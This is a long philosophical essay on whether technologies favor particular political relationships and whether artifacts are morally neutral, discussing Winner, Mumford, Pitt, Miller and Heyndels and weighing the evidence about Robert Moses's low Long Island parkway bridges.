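# Do technologies favor particular political relationships, and does that make them more or less ethical?

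## The two questions and the terms they need

Philosophers, historians and political scientists study the politics of technology, or how the things people make affect who has power over whom. They use the word artifact for anything people make for a purpose, from a bridge to a software system. Some argue that certain artifacts favor certain ways of ruling. In their view, large irrigation works, for example, bring central command, while hand tools let a village run itself. Others reply that only people and institutions have politics, so it is a mistake to look for freedom or oppression in artifacts themselves.

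The dispute involves a causal question and a moral one, which are easy to confuse. The causal question is whether some technologies favor particular relationships of power. The moral question is whether favoring such a relationship makes a technology better or worse.

Answering the causal question does not settle the moral one. Suppose that a sailing ship in a storm will sink unless the whole crew obeys one captain. Someone could test that claim by comparing voyages, but the results would not show whether the captain's authority is a good thing. A passenger may think obedience is justified if it gets the ship to port. A sailor may agree that the ship needs one captain whom everyone obeys and still hold that the crew should elect the captain, or that the owners should stop sending ships out in winter. The moral answer does not settle the causal one either, because objecting to a captain's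 authority is not evidence that a ship can do without it.

### Plato's ship and Mumford's two technics

Ships have long served as examples in this argument. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates answers the complaint that philosophers are useless to their cities by asking his listeners to picture a shipmaster who is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but a little deaf, short-sighted and similarly poor at navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the shipmaster or get him drunk, take over the ship, feast on its stores and praise as a navigator whichever man is most cunning at getting control. They call the one person who has studied the seasons, winds and stars a useless star-gazer. The shipmaster stands for the people of Athens, the sailors for its politicians and the star-gazer for the philosopher.

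Plato uses the ship, and a few lines later the physician whom the sick must seek out, to argue that ruling is a skill and that people who lack it should submit to people who have it. He doesn't claim that ships themselves affect the government of Athens. His argument depends on a city being like a ship, which is open to doubt because a crew has usually agreed on the port, while citizens often disagree about where their city should go. A reader can therefore accept that ships need pilots without accepting his conclusion about ruling.

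The American critic Lewis Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, argued from history instead. He held that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since late Neolithic times in the Near East. The first, which he called democratic technics, is small-scale production that relies mainly on human skill and animal energy and stays under the direction of the craftsman or farmer, even when it uses machines. He thought it weak but durable. The second, authoritarian technics, began, he argued, around the fourth millennium BC, when kings used writing, mathematics, irrigation and coercion to organize thousands of people into work armies, military armies and bureaucracies. He considered these systems immensely powerful but unstable, because villages resisted them and one missing link in the chain of command could bring a whole system down. Mumford believed that mechanization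 and automation had since fixed their worst weakness, which was their dependence on people with purposes of their own.

He thought modern people put up with this because they had accepted a "magnificent bribe": food, transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that even a small minority could not get before, on condition that they ask for nothing the system does not provide. He granted that the goods were real, and he offered the essay as a warning, not a prediction.

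Mumford's scheme is hard to test. He says the earliest authoritarian machines consisted of people under orders, so command is part of what he means by technics, and such technics go together with command by definition. His labels also combine description with moral judgment, so anyone who agrees to call a way of working "authoritarian" has more or less answered both the causal and the moral question.

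### Winner's definitions and his two kinds of claim

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner treats Mumford's two traditions as one example of the belief that some technologies are political by their nature, and he is more careful than Mumford with the terms. The essay first appeared in *Modern Technology*, a 1980 issue of the journal Daedalus. The philosophers Anthony Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, credit it with shaping how the subject is studied today.

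By politics Winner means "arrangements of power and authority in human associations", together with what people do within those arrangements. In this sense a foreman and a work crew have politics, just as a parliament does. By technology he means "all of modern practical artifice", though he prefers to speak of particular technologies, "smaller or larger pieces or systems of hardware of a specific kind". He deliberately leaves out broader notions such as the French writer Jacques Ellul's "technique", which includes methods of organization as well as machines. Because Winner defines hardware separately from authority, he can ask whether the two go together and find that they don't.

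Winner distinguishes two ways an artifact can have politics. In the first, the design or arrangement of a device settles an issue in a community. He believed Robert Moses's low bridges on Long Island did this by keeping buses off the parkways. Such technologies are flexible, in that somebody could have built a similar device with quite different results, so explaining the outcome means including the people who chose the design. The second kind, which he calls inherently political technologies, seem to "require, or to be strongly compatible with" one sort of power relationship and not another. He argues that redesigning these makes little difference and that the important decision is whether to adopt them at all.

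Someone who objects to the political relationship a technology favors can ask for another design if the technology is flexible, but if it is inherently political, they can either refuse it or accept it along with that relationship. Winner thinks both kinds of technology exist and that they overlap, since a single transport or communication system may be flexible in some respects and completely intractable in others.

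### Requirement, compatibility and where they apply

The phrase "require, or to be strongly compatible with" combines two claims of very different strength. A technology that requires a certain relationship among people cannot work in practice without it, while one that is strongly compatible with that relationship suits it but could work without it. Winner also distinguishes internal conditions, which are relations among the people who run the technology, from external conditions, which are relations in the society around it. He complains that writers on these matters often don't make clear which claim they are making.

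The two distinctions together give four kinds of claim, and his essay contains an example of each, though he does not set them out in a table. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, argued in 1872 that a cotton mill cannot run without discipline among its workers, whoever owns it. The environmentalist Denis Hayes wrote in 1977 that safe reliance on nuclear power as the main source of energy might be possible only in a totalitarian state. Winner judged that many large technical systems are highly compatible with centralized management, but left open whether they need it. Advocates of solar power said that it suits a democratic society, but not that it requires one.

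| | Internal: among those who run the technology | External: in the wider society |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirement** | A cotton mill needs workers who submit to fixed hours and to orders (Engels) | Safe reliance on nuclear power may need a totalitarian state (Hayes) |
| **Strong compatibility** | Many large technical systems suit centralized, hierarchical management (Winner) | Solar power suits a democratic, egalitarian society (its advocates) |

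Each cell needs a different kind of evidence. One mill that ran well for years without anyone in authority would refute Engels. A single counterexample would do little to weaken a claim of compatibility, which concerns what usually happens and has to be tested by comparing many cases. Defenders of external claims must also show how an arrangement extends to people who never touch the equipment. Hayes made claims in both rows. He wrote about nuclear power in terms of necessity, but called dispersed solar sources only "more compatible" with equity and freedom than centralized ones. Disproving his first claim would not disprove the second.

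Winner doubts that internal and external political relationships can stay separate for long. He observes that Americans have long been content to think that democracy stops at the factory gates and that this does no harm to political freedom. Against this he cites a 1976 study by Leonard Silk and David Vogel, which found American executives impatient with "one man, one vote" and inclined to treat the firm's pattern of authority as a model for the rest of society. Winner calls such findings far from conclusive, which seems right, because the kind of government executives would like is weak evidence of how their machinery affects government.

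The lower row of the table also causes a difficulty for Winner's main division. Near the end of the essay, he writes that no alternative design would make a significant difference for inherently political technologies. That is true if a technology really requires a particular political arrangement, but much less plausible if it merely suits one. Winner himself expects the social results of renewable energy to depend on the particular hardware and institutions that people build. Strong compatibility probably belongs nearer to the flexible cases than his definition places it.

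Later writers have wanted more than two grades. Longo and Coeckelbergh describe how Jenny Davis extended Winner's approach in a 2020 book on affordances, which are actions that an artifact makes possible, easier or harder for a given user. In Davis's vocabulary, an artifact may demand or refuse an action, or more mildly request, encourage, discourage or allow one, with different effects on different people. Longo and Coeckelbergh present this as an advance on Winner, who they say "sticks to" what technologies require. That is a little unfair, since his definition also includes the weaker "suits", but he said almost nothing about the cases between "requires" and "suits", which probably include most of the interesting ones.

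### What "required" means

In these arguments, "required" means practically necessary, and Winner is explicit that he does not mean logically necessary. A four-sided triangle is logically impossible, while a ship without a captain is possible but, on this view, would not get far, much like a car without wheels. Winner attributes a belief of this kind to Plato, that a ship at sea needs one captain and an unquestioningly obedient crew. This goes somewhat beyond the passage in *Republic*, where Plato assumes that a skilled pilot should rule and focuses on who counts as skilled.

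Because the necessity is practical, it always depends on conditions. To say that a technology requires a particular relationship is to say that people must accept that relationship if they want to run the technology to a given standard in given circumstances. Critics can dispute any part of this claim. Winner shows that circumstances matter when he notes that a ship out of service at the dock needs only a caretaker. He also concedes that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense, since people make and maintain these systems and could give them up. He worries that once a system is in place and a great deal depends on it, giving it up no longer looks like a choice.

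Setting the standard for what counts as working takes moral judgment, even though the matter looks factual. Suppose a factory produces slightly less when its workers vote on the schedule than when a manager sets it. Whether the factory "requires" a manager depends on whether the lost output counts as the factory failing to work, and no measurement of output can decide that. Winner likewise holds that whether large systems require central control is "not solely" an empirical question. Claims of practical necessity, he argues, have to be weighed against other claims, such as that it is good for sailors to share in the command of a ship. He thinks this weighing seldom happens in societies that depend on large technical systems, where people answer appeals to liberty or equality by saying that this is no way to run a railroad. The two questions are still distinct, because once people have set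 the standard, what it takes to meet it is a matter of fact.

### Determinism and its opposite

Technological determinism is the claim that technology develops by its own logic and then shapes society to fit. The historian Merritt Roe Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to a remark by Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill gives a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives "society with the industrial capitalist". A person can believe that technology develops by its own logic without believing that it shapes society, or the reverse.

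Winner calls the opposite view the social determination of technology. Its adherents explain a technology's effects entirely by the social or economic system in which people use it. Social constructivism is a later, more detailed view of the same kind. Its proponents hold that social groups determine what a technology means and does, so its physical features do not determine its effects.

Winner thinks each view leaves out half of the explanation. He agrees with the critics of determinism that it ignores the interests and money that decide which machines people build. But the critics' maxim, taken literally, implies that technical things do not matter at all. Once scholars had found the powerful people behind a machine, they would have nothing left to learn from the machine itself, and could study it exactly as they study welfare policy or taxation. Winner wants attention to the objects to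 complement the social explanation, not replace it. Much of the field has come to agree with him, at least in part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, philosophers in the second half of the twentieth century turned away from the view of technology as a self-contained force and came to see its development as the result of choices, though not always intended ones.

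That shift does not rule out inherently political technologies, although critics sometimes write as if it did. Someone who believes that a cotton mill needs discipline can also believe that people invented the mill for profit, that they might have invented something else, and that a community is free to do without it. The belief about discipline concerns only what follows if a community builds the mill and wants it to run.

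## The view that technologies are neutral

Many people who doubt that technologies favor particular political relationships start from the neutrality thesis, a broader claim that artifacts cannot hold moral or political values, so it makes sense to judge only people and their choices. On this view, a knife is neither good nor bad, whether somebody murders with it or peels an orange for a starving man. In *Technology and Neutrality*, the philosopher Sybren Heyndels (2023) quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky and the mathematician Hannah Fry talking this way. Chomsky compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. Fry pointed out that GPS, invented for launching nuclear missiles, now helps deliver pizzas.

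Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis, and few of its supporters have argued for it at length. The main exception is Joseph Pitt of Virginia Tech, who did so in a 2014 chapter, "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". His interest in the subject began in the late 1970s, when he saw a bumper sticker at his university that read "Guns Don't Kill, People Do", as he recalls in *The Author Replies*, a 2000 response to critics. He thought the slogan was partly right but left something out.

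### Pitt's argument

Pitt defines a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs", by a person or a group, that motivates what they do. Somebody who values safety, in this sense, prefers a world with fewer accidents and acts to bring it about. Pitt accepts that he must not choose a meaning of "value" on which artifacts could never have any, because the definition alone would then settle the question in his favor.

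Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs the main argument in three steps:

1. If artifacts embody values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values empirically, from the artifacts.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. So artifacts embody no values, or embody them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt supports the second step with Winner's example of the low bridges on Long Island. He is willing to suppose that Robert Moses wanted to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from the beaches. But he asks the reader to point to the value in a drawing of one of the overpasses. If a critic points to the arrow marked with the height, that is a distance. The drawing has other distances too, such as the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to pick out one of them as a moral value. In the finished bridge he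 sees only bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what color the values are and how much they weigh. He concludes that any racist aims were in Moses rather than in the bridges.

Someone might reply that values are real properties that can't be reduced to anything physical, which is how the English philosopher G. E. Moore thought of goodness. Pitt answers that we still wouldn't know where in the bridge to look for them, so the talk of values remains a metaphor. The reply also changes the subject, because the values would now belong to the bridge rather than to Moses, and how a bridge could have values of its own would need a good deal of explaining.

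Pitt also argues from the number of people involved. Every artifact results from many decisions, and the people who make and use it want different things. The president of Virginia Tech may value the football stadium for the prestige it brings, while a player sees it as a step toward a professional career and somebody else thinks it doesn't belong at a university. An F-16 is a weapon, but some people who hate war find it beautiful as a piece of engineering. He thinks it would be arbitrary to pick one of these values and call it the value of the stadium or the plane.

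The "trivial sense" in the conclusion comes from the philosopher of science Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists cannot decide how much evidence is enough without weighing the consequences of being wrong. Engineers who choose a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling have likewise weighed money against safety, and one could say the ceiling embodies their choice. Pitt doesn't object to this, but he thinks it shows only that human decisions involve values, which everybody already knew, and nothing about the ceiling itself.

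### Strong and weak neutrality

Heyndels interprets the thesis strongly, as the claim that artifacts necessarily embody no moral values. This covers every possible artifact, so no number of neutral examples could establish it. A single possible artifact that embodied a moral value would refute it, even if nobody ever built it. Historians dispute whether Moses built his bridges low for the reason Winner gave, but the strong version is false if somebody could build a bridge low for that reason and it would embody a racist value.

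Critics can therefore refute strong neutrality without finding moral values in spoons and paper clips. But a critic who refutes it with the example of a gas chamber has shown nothing about rifles, cotton mills or telephones, and has to argue about each separately.

One of several weaker versions of this view is that artifacts do embody values, but the values always conflict and cancel out. Heyndels doubts that anybody can make sense of adding up values in this way. The philosopher Luciano Floridi raises a different objection in *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2024), which OEB also carried. He grants that a technology may look static when moral forces push and pull it in different directions, but he denies that this makes it neutral, just as the rope in a tug-of-war may hardly move while both teams are pulling. He adds that the forces are often unequal.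 His example is nuclear energy, whose dual use is a fact about what people can do with it and doesn't show that it is morally neutral.

Another weak version is that an artifact has so many values attached to it that we say nothing significant by naming any of them. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, point out that Pitt says he has mainly been defending this version. That is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same chapter that technologies "cannot in any legitimate sense embody values", and critics have mostly attacked the remark.

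In the version Chomsky and Fry seem to have in mind, whether an artifact is good or bad depends on how people use it. This is plausible for hammers, which have many uses, but less so for an artifact with only one. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (2000), in *Reductionist Philosophy of Technology*, objected to Pitt's earlier claim that tools are "inherently ideologically neutral" by pointing to biological weapons that kill soldiers and babies alike. She holds that a thing can't be neutral if people designed it for indiscriminate killing and nobody can use it in a way that thwarts that purpose. A defender of neutrality might say that a government could keep such a weapon purely as a deterrent. But it would deter only because of what would happen if somebody used it, so this is hardly a separate use.

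### Miller's objections

Miller accuses Pitt of breaking his own rule. Only people can endorse things, so if a value is an endorsement, a bridge can't have one. The conclusion then follows from the definition, without any examination of actual bridges. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether material things can embody values. He also doubts that values must motivate anyone, since a person can value the beauty of mathematics without wanting to do any.

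The charge seems fair, and Heyndels puts it more simply. Fairness and loyalty are values that people endorse, and Pitt has confused the act of endorsing them with the values themselves. But Heyndels notes that this undermines only Pitt's claim that nobody can identify values in artifacts, not his demand that they should be identifiable.

Miller rejects that demand as well. He imagines a blind woman who values excellence in archery and collects memorabilia of great archers, but cannot recognize a good archer. A good archer still has that excellence. Heyndels replies that the woman might be able to tell from how the archer talks, or by feeling how steadily he draws the bow, and that even if she couldn't, other people could. Similarly, someone who has never programmed can't tell from the code of X, formerly Twitter, whether it favors its owner's posts, but someone who can program might.

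Miller's other example is the city bench with high dividers between the seats, which keep homeless people from lying down. He thinks such designs work well partly because most passers-by never notice what the dividers are for. Heyndels agrees but replies that "hard to notice" is not the same as "impossible to identify", and that Miller has given no example of a value that is impossible to identify. Such an example would be surprising, because Miller goes on to argue that designers and historians can identify values in artifacts.

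Miller proposes that an artifact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a function laden with that value well, and there is no other reasonable justification for those features. The bench dividers would presumably qualify if keeping people from sleeping there were the only good explanation for them, but not if they also served as armrests for old people who need help standing up. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Miller thinks values can get into artifacts in other ways, as when the makers of color film chose pigments that captured light skin well and dark skin badly.

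He responds to the stadium example by arguing that people can disagree about what an object means even though its meaning is shared. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill because people share a belief that it is, and it remains one if somebody disagrees. The object also limits how anyone can plausibly interpret it. A university that didn't care about football would not have built such a large stadium, and it would be hard to see a dozen dingy bleachers as a monument to prestige.

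Miller has a more interesting reply to the charge of triviality. He accepts that all human decisions involve values, but artifacts can outlast both the people who made the decisions and the opinions those people held. Taking Winner's history as true for the sake of argument, he says that Moses's bridges went on restricting black New Yorkers long after much of the country had turned against segregation. Similarly, the builders of the city's subway could have made it accessible to people with disabilities at the start, but doing so now would mean digging much of it up again. Computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal in 2016. People are reluctant to replace such systems, partly because nobody fully remembers how they work. Miller concludes that artifacts' material properties make them part of the moral and political order, even before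 anyone uses them well or badly.

### Finding values through functions

Heyndels thinks Pitt went wrong earlier, when he treated a bridge as bricks and stones. A physicist could record a hammer's mass, shape and composition without recording that it is a hammer. A hammer has a function, so it can work well, work badly or be broken, while a stone on a beach can't malfunction. A description of an artifact as an artifact therefore has to include its function and its makers' intentions, which a physicist's list probably wouldn't contain.

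Heyndels says that anyone who insists functions are unidentifiable would have to dismiss a lot of respectable research. Historians can investigate what designers intended, and sociologists and anthropologists study effects that nobody intended. Heyndels separates functions that help explain why a thing exists from functions that only contribute to some larger system, and notes that either sort may be intended or unintended. People make light switches because they want to turn lights on and off. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing, but its usefulness for killing helps explain why people kept producing it. A totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity without anyone in the tribe having planned or noticed this. A camera that follows a white woman's face but not a black man's, as an HP model did in 2009, adds to existing inequalities, whatever its makers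 wanted.

Heyndels's last step is from functions to values. People can approve or disapprove of intentions. If designers make an artifact for a good or bad purpose, and most people then use it for that purpose, Heyndels thinks we may say that it embodies the corresponding value. For example, Dutch sea dikes embody safety, and the gas chambers of the Holocaust embody the racism of the people who ordered them. If later users turn an artifact to very different purposes, the value it embodies can change too. In cases like the camera, which don't require a bad intention, he says the artifact goes against the value of fairness because of what it contributes to.

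Costa and Andrade use functions to answer the argument about too many values. A carpenter may make a chair for money or out of pride, but neither motive makes it a chair. It is still for sitting on even if a guest throws it at somebody. Similarly, the president's wish for prestige and the player's hopes of a career are people's motives concerning the stadium, not alternatives to its function, which is to let a crowd watch football. This answers the supposed arbitrariness, but one still has to say what is morally valuable about letting a crowd watch football.

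### What Pitt can answer

Pitt could accept nearly everything in the last few paragraphs about functions. A historian who finds out what a bench is for has found out what its designers wanted, probably from their letters or the minutes of a council meeting. So when Heyndels says that the bench embodies a value, Pitt can treat this as shorthand for saying that its designers wanted homeless people to go elsewhere and that the bench works as they hoped. This doesn't imply that the bench itself contains a value. Heyndels himself writes that the values in artifacts derive from human intentions, or from culpable ignorance of social inequality, so the disagreement begins to look like one about the word "embody".

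Miller denies that the dispute is only about words. If death camps are evil in themselves, he argues, engineers should refuse to build them even in an emergency, such as a plague of zombies. If the camps are neutral, engineers have to weigh their good uses against their bad ones. But Pitt could surely condemn the camps by condemning every plan anyone has for them.

Identifying a function is also different from identifying a moral value. Council minutes might prove that the dividers are there to stop people from lying down, but not whether this is cruel to the homeless or considerate to passengers who want a seat. Heyndels moves quickly from "we can identify functions" to "we can identify moral values", and Pitt can object that only functions can be identified empirically. But this objection doesn't rescue his original argument. Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a state of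 affairs, whether good or bad, and the minutes do record what the council endorsed. He would have to reply that this is a fact about the council and not about the bench.

He can make a similar reply about durability. A boulder that rolls onto a road may block buses for fifty years, but nobody thinks it embodies a value, so lasting effects are not enough to show that the bridge does. The bridge differs from the boulder because somebody put it there for a reason, so the argument depends again on Moses's intentions.

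These replies are reasonable, but they defend a narrower claim than many people mean by neutrality. Even if Pitt is right that there are no values in the bridge, buses still can't get under it. Whether an artifact favors one relationship of power over another depends on its effects, and an artifact with no values can have large effects. The argument about embodied values therefore doesn't settle whether technologies favor particular political relationships.

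Pitt seems to go further when he writes that machines "don't make you do anything". Miller offers everyday counterexamples. A wall around a luxury housing complex makes the neighbors walk around it, and a toilet seat deliberately tilted downward gets employees back to their desks sooner. Pitt can reply that these people still choose, and people can often refuse a technology. In his replies to critics, he mentions the cancelled American particle collider and an elevated highway in Toronto that was abandoned partway. He also says that anyone tired of being a New York stockbroker can take up subsistence farming in west Texas, if they will accept the consequences. But his opponents are talking about those consequences. If a technology makes one way of living easy and another very hard, more people will live the first way, even though all of them are free to choose.

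### The gun in each account

Guns are the favorite example in this dispute. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* contrasts two views. The National Rifle Association holds that guns are innocent means and only the user matters. The other view is that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them. A person can believe both that only the shooter is to blame and that the free circulation of guns changes a society.

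Pitt holds that a person who shoots somebody has chosen to use a machine to do it and can't blame the machine. Those who think the ethics of a technology depend entirely on how people use it would add that a murderer's intended victim could use the same pistol in self-defense.

Miller concedes that a gun floating in outer space is neutral, since nobody is there for it to harm. He thinks the values in artifacts are always relative to a setting in which people use them. The question is whether, in a given setting, the value is in the gun or only in what people do with it. Miller discusses the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's view that a gun makes the person carrying it a potential gunman and the adversary a potential victim. Miller carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in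 the South Bronx, wrote that it was like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger. Because experiences differ this much, Miller prefers not to rest the case against neutrality on how it feels to hold a gun.

Under Heyndels's own rule about physical features, guns probably fall into different groups. Most features of a hunting rifle have a reasonable justification that has nothing to do with killing people, but that would be harder to say of a feature whose only advantage is letting one person shoot a crowd quickly. The result of his test also depends on the gun, since designers made infantry rifles to kill enemy soldiers and starting pistols to start races. If most owners of a model only fire it at paper targets, its lethal design doesn't settle which value it embodies, because on his account actual use counts as well. This brings him closer to the use-dependent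 version of neutrality than he acknowledges.

In *A Philosophy of Gun Violence* (2022), Alan Reid argues that guns are inherently non-neutral because they are predisposed to a particular intentional use. Even if he is right about the predisposition, most people judge a robber and a police officer differently although both carry guns for their lethal capacity, so something other than the gun's function must explain the difference.

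Costa and Andrade hold that the shooter is guilty and that guns make what happens worse. They say nobody can deny that tighter limits on high-caliber weapons would have prevented school massacres such as Columbine. Many people do deny it, and although the claim may be correct, it needs evidence about crime and law. An essay from Santa Clara University argues more modestly that a gun compels nobody to kill, but that having one can affect a person's habits and incline them toward it. This is also a claim about effects, and Pitt could accept it and still hold that there are no values in the gun.

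### Who is responsible

Pitt suspects that people who find values in machines want something other than themselves to blame. This doesn't describe his opponents very well. As Costa and Andrade remark, no court would be persuaded by a defendant who said that the machine gun made him do it, and the critics of neutrality aren't proposing that courts should accept that defense.

Miller adds that claiming neutrality is just as useful for avoiding blame. Arms companies can say they merely supply tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as concerned with technical matters, not politics. He later wrote that he had exploited the technician's "often blind devotion to his task", and that technology's apparent moral neutrality had left such people without scruples. Floridi, in *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral*,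 similarly criticizes firms that test driverless cars and chatbots on the public and use small print to shift responsibility to users.

Still, Pitt is right that responsibility belongs to people. A rifle can't regret anything or pay damages. Heyndels, who rejects neutrality, agrees that blame should fall on people. But Pitt's slogan directs attention to the last person to use the technology. According to Costa and Andrade, in 2023 Pitt traced the failures of facial recognition programs on black faces to the programmers who had trained them. Costa and Andrade object that the programmers may not have been biased at all. But people still chose the photographs and decided that the program was ready to sell, and they can be at fault for carelessness even if they meant no harm. Similarly, a murderer is fully responsible for the murder, but that doesn't excuse a gun dealer who knew what the customer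 was planning.

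## The view that designs settle political disputes

Winner's first claim is about the effects of artifacts, whether or not they embody values. He argues that a design can settle an issue that people would otherwise have to fight out in a legislature or on a picket line. It can do so through consequences that are "logically and temporally prior to any of its professed uses". For example, before the first driver sets out for the beach on a parkway, the height of the overpasses has already determined which vehicles can go. People mostly judge technologies by their uses, as when they complain that a party has used television to sell a candidate, and Winner thinks this misses the earlier effects.

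Winner writes that Louis Napoleon had Baron Haussmann drive broad avenues through Paris to prevent a repeat of the street fighting of 1848, and that American universities put up concrete buildings and huge plazas around 1970 to defuse student demonstrations. He also cites the historian David Noble, who studied two ways of automating machine tools. In record/playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements. In numerical control, a programmer wrote the instructions, usually in an office. The two systems had similar electronic and mechanical parts, but the choice between them affected how much managers had to rely on machinists.

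A claim that a design settled a political dispute needs evidence that the design caused the outcome, rather than something else that happened at the same time. Showing that someone planned the outcome requires separate evidence.

### Moses's overpasses

Robert Moses built many of the roads, parks and bridges in and around New York from the 1920s on. In *The Power Broker*, his 1974 biography of Moses, Robert Caro wrote that Moses wanted to limit the use of state parks by poor and lower-middle-class families. In Caro's account, Moses vetoed a branch of the Long Island Rail Road to Jones Beach, his large public park on the ocean. He then told Sidney Shapiro, one of his engineers, to build the bridges over the new parkways too low for buses, so buses had to take slow local roads.

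Winner retold this in three paragraphs. He counted about two hundred low overpasses, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the curb, when buses were twelve feet tall. In his account, white people with cars could drive to the beach, but poor and black New Yorkers, who normally used public transit, could not take the parkways. The story is now famous well beyond universities. When Pete Buttigieg, then US transportation secretary, alluded to it at a press conference in November 2021, Republican politicians mocked him and journalists went back to check it.

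The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, had already looked into Caro's sources and found two interviews, conducted almost half a century after Moses began building the parkways. One was with Shapiro. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, who remembered driving under a bridge, noticing how low it was and buying a yardstick to measure the next one, which was eleven feet high at the curb. Koppelman said he knew at once what Moses had done, but he was inferring the motive from the height, so Shapiro is the only witness to an order. *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (Brasuell, 2021) reports that Glenn Kessler, the Washington Post's fact checker, noted that Caro's footnotes name nobody else.

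Shapiro is a fairly good witness. He was close to Moses, had received the instructions himself, and seems to have told the story with approval, so he had no obvious reason to make Moses look bad. Still, one man's memory of a conversation decades earlier, with no memo to support it, is weak evidence for the purpose of two hundred bridges.

Joerges also offers an innocent explanation for the low bridges. American civil engineers told him that it made no sense to pay for higher ones, because the rules kept buses off the parkways anyway. Authorities across the United States barred all commercial vehicles, including trucks and buses, from parkways. Timothy Davis, who studied scenic roads, wrote to Joerges that parkways began in the nineteenth century as long, thin parks with a carriage drive through them. Their managers kept out heavy wagons and rarely admitted horse-drawn sightseeing buses, and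 they extended the rule to motor vehicles. Joerges knew of one exception, the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus companies won access after a long argument.

If that were the whole explanation, Moses's bridges should be about as low as everyone else's. In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, compared 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 structures on other parkways of the time. Brasuell reports that he found Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives Campanella's average for the eastbound side as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet.

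NYC Urbanism concludes that Moses probably had the bridges lowered to keep poor and minority New Yorkers away from Jones Beach. That may be right, but the measurements don't prove it. A builder who knew that buses were legally barred from the road might have lowered the bridges to save money, whatever he thought of bus passengers. And if a twelve-foot bus couldn't have passed under the bridges on the other parkways, Moses didn't need lower ones to block buses, so the difference in height is weaker evidence of a plan. The comparison does rule out the defense that his bridges were ordinary for their time.

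Moses certainly meant to keep buses off his parkways, since that was the rule on parkways generally. The claim that he lowered the bridges to keep poor people from the beach depends mainly on Shapiro, with some support from Campanella's figures and the vetoed railroad branch. There is less reason to think he aimed the bridges at black people in particular. In the passage from Caro that NYC Urbanism reproduces, the "further measures" against black visitors were permits. Buses needed one to enter a state park, and black groups found it very difficult to get one, especially for Jones Beach. Winner conflates the bridges and the permits in his summary. Joerges calls Moses a "structural racist" who left existing race and class relations as they were, but says he never pursued explicitly racist schemes, which is too generous if Caro is right about the permits.

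### What the overpasses did

The bridges do stop buses. *Path Dependence* (Ein Habar, 2023), a Harvard law paper on urban highways, begins with a bus carrying students home from spring break in April 2018, which hit a low overpass on the Southern State Parkway. Six passengers were seriously hurt and 37 others had lesser injuries. A police officer said the driver evidently didn't know about the parkway system and its ban on commercial vehicles.

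It is harder to say whether the bridges kept people away from Jones Beach. In some retellings, the parkways were the only way to reach the shore. Joerges quotes a German journal article that says Moses made sure of this and that Winner himself discovered the low bridges. Neither detail is in Winner's essay. Long Island had a railroad long before Moses built the parkways, and ordinary roads ran alongside and across them. Price was also an obstacle. In a 1951 report to the mayor, Moses complained that the fare of 80 cents each way was driving low-income families to Coney Island, which was badly overcrowded.

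The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied to Joerges in the same journal and printed a bus timetable with their article. In an email discussion among historians of computing, Berry (2015) quotes them as saying they had considered publishing the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". But a timetable can only show that buses run, and Caro claimed only that the local roads made a bus trip to the beach discouragingly long, not that they made it impossible.

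Joerges adds that Jones Beach stayed largely white even after many more black New Yorkers had cars. That would suggest that the bridges were not the main cause, but he admits relying on correspondents' impressions. Neither he nor Winner gives figures for who visited the beach before or after the parkways opened. So there is good evidence that the bridges affected buses, but very little about how much they affected who visited the beach.

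People often cite Joerges as having debunked the Moses story, but in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), a response to Woolgar and Cooper, he denies that this was his aim. He writes that his version is open to challenge, that he deliberately chose historians who were revising Moses's reputation, and that Moses's intentions matter little to his argument. He was attacking the theory that builders can make social relationships permanent through what they build. In his view, the power of a built thing comes from people's rights over it, such as the right to own or use it, and only rarely and trivially from its shape.

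The parkway is a good test of that view. If New York lifted its ban on buses tomorrow, bus operators would immediately gain the right to use the road, but their buses still wouldn't fit under the overpasses. Fixing that would mean rebuilding a great many overpasses, and someone would have to persuade the state to pay for the work.

### Does the claim need this case?

James Sumner, a historian in the same email discussion as Berry, says his students always end up arguing about the bridges, which take up little of the essay. He suspects this is because a racist bridge sounds so strange to newcomers. He also suspects that many people who learned the principle from the bridges have since noticed enough other examples to still believe it if this one turned out to be false.

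Some American roads are better-documented examples, because we can know who lost their homes without reconstructing a private conversation. According to Ein Habar, the planners of the interstate highways ran the urban sections where they expected the least political resistance, mostly through black and low-income neighborhoods, and displaced about a million people. The choice of route determined who would lose their homes before anyone drove on the road. Ein Habar thinks the planners' motives were mainly economic, and that car, oil, cement and rubber companies had lobbied hard for the system.

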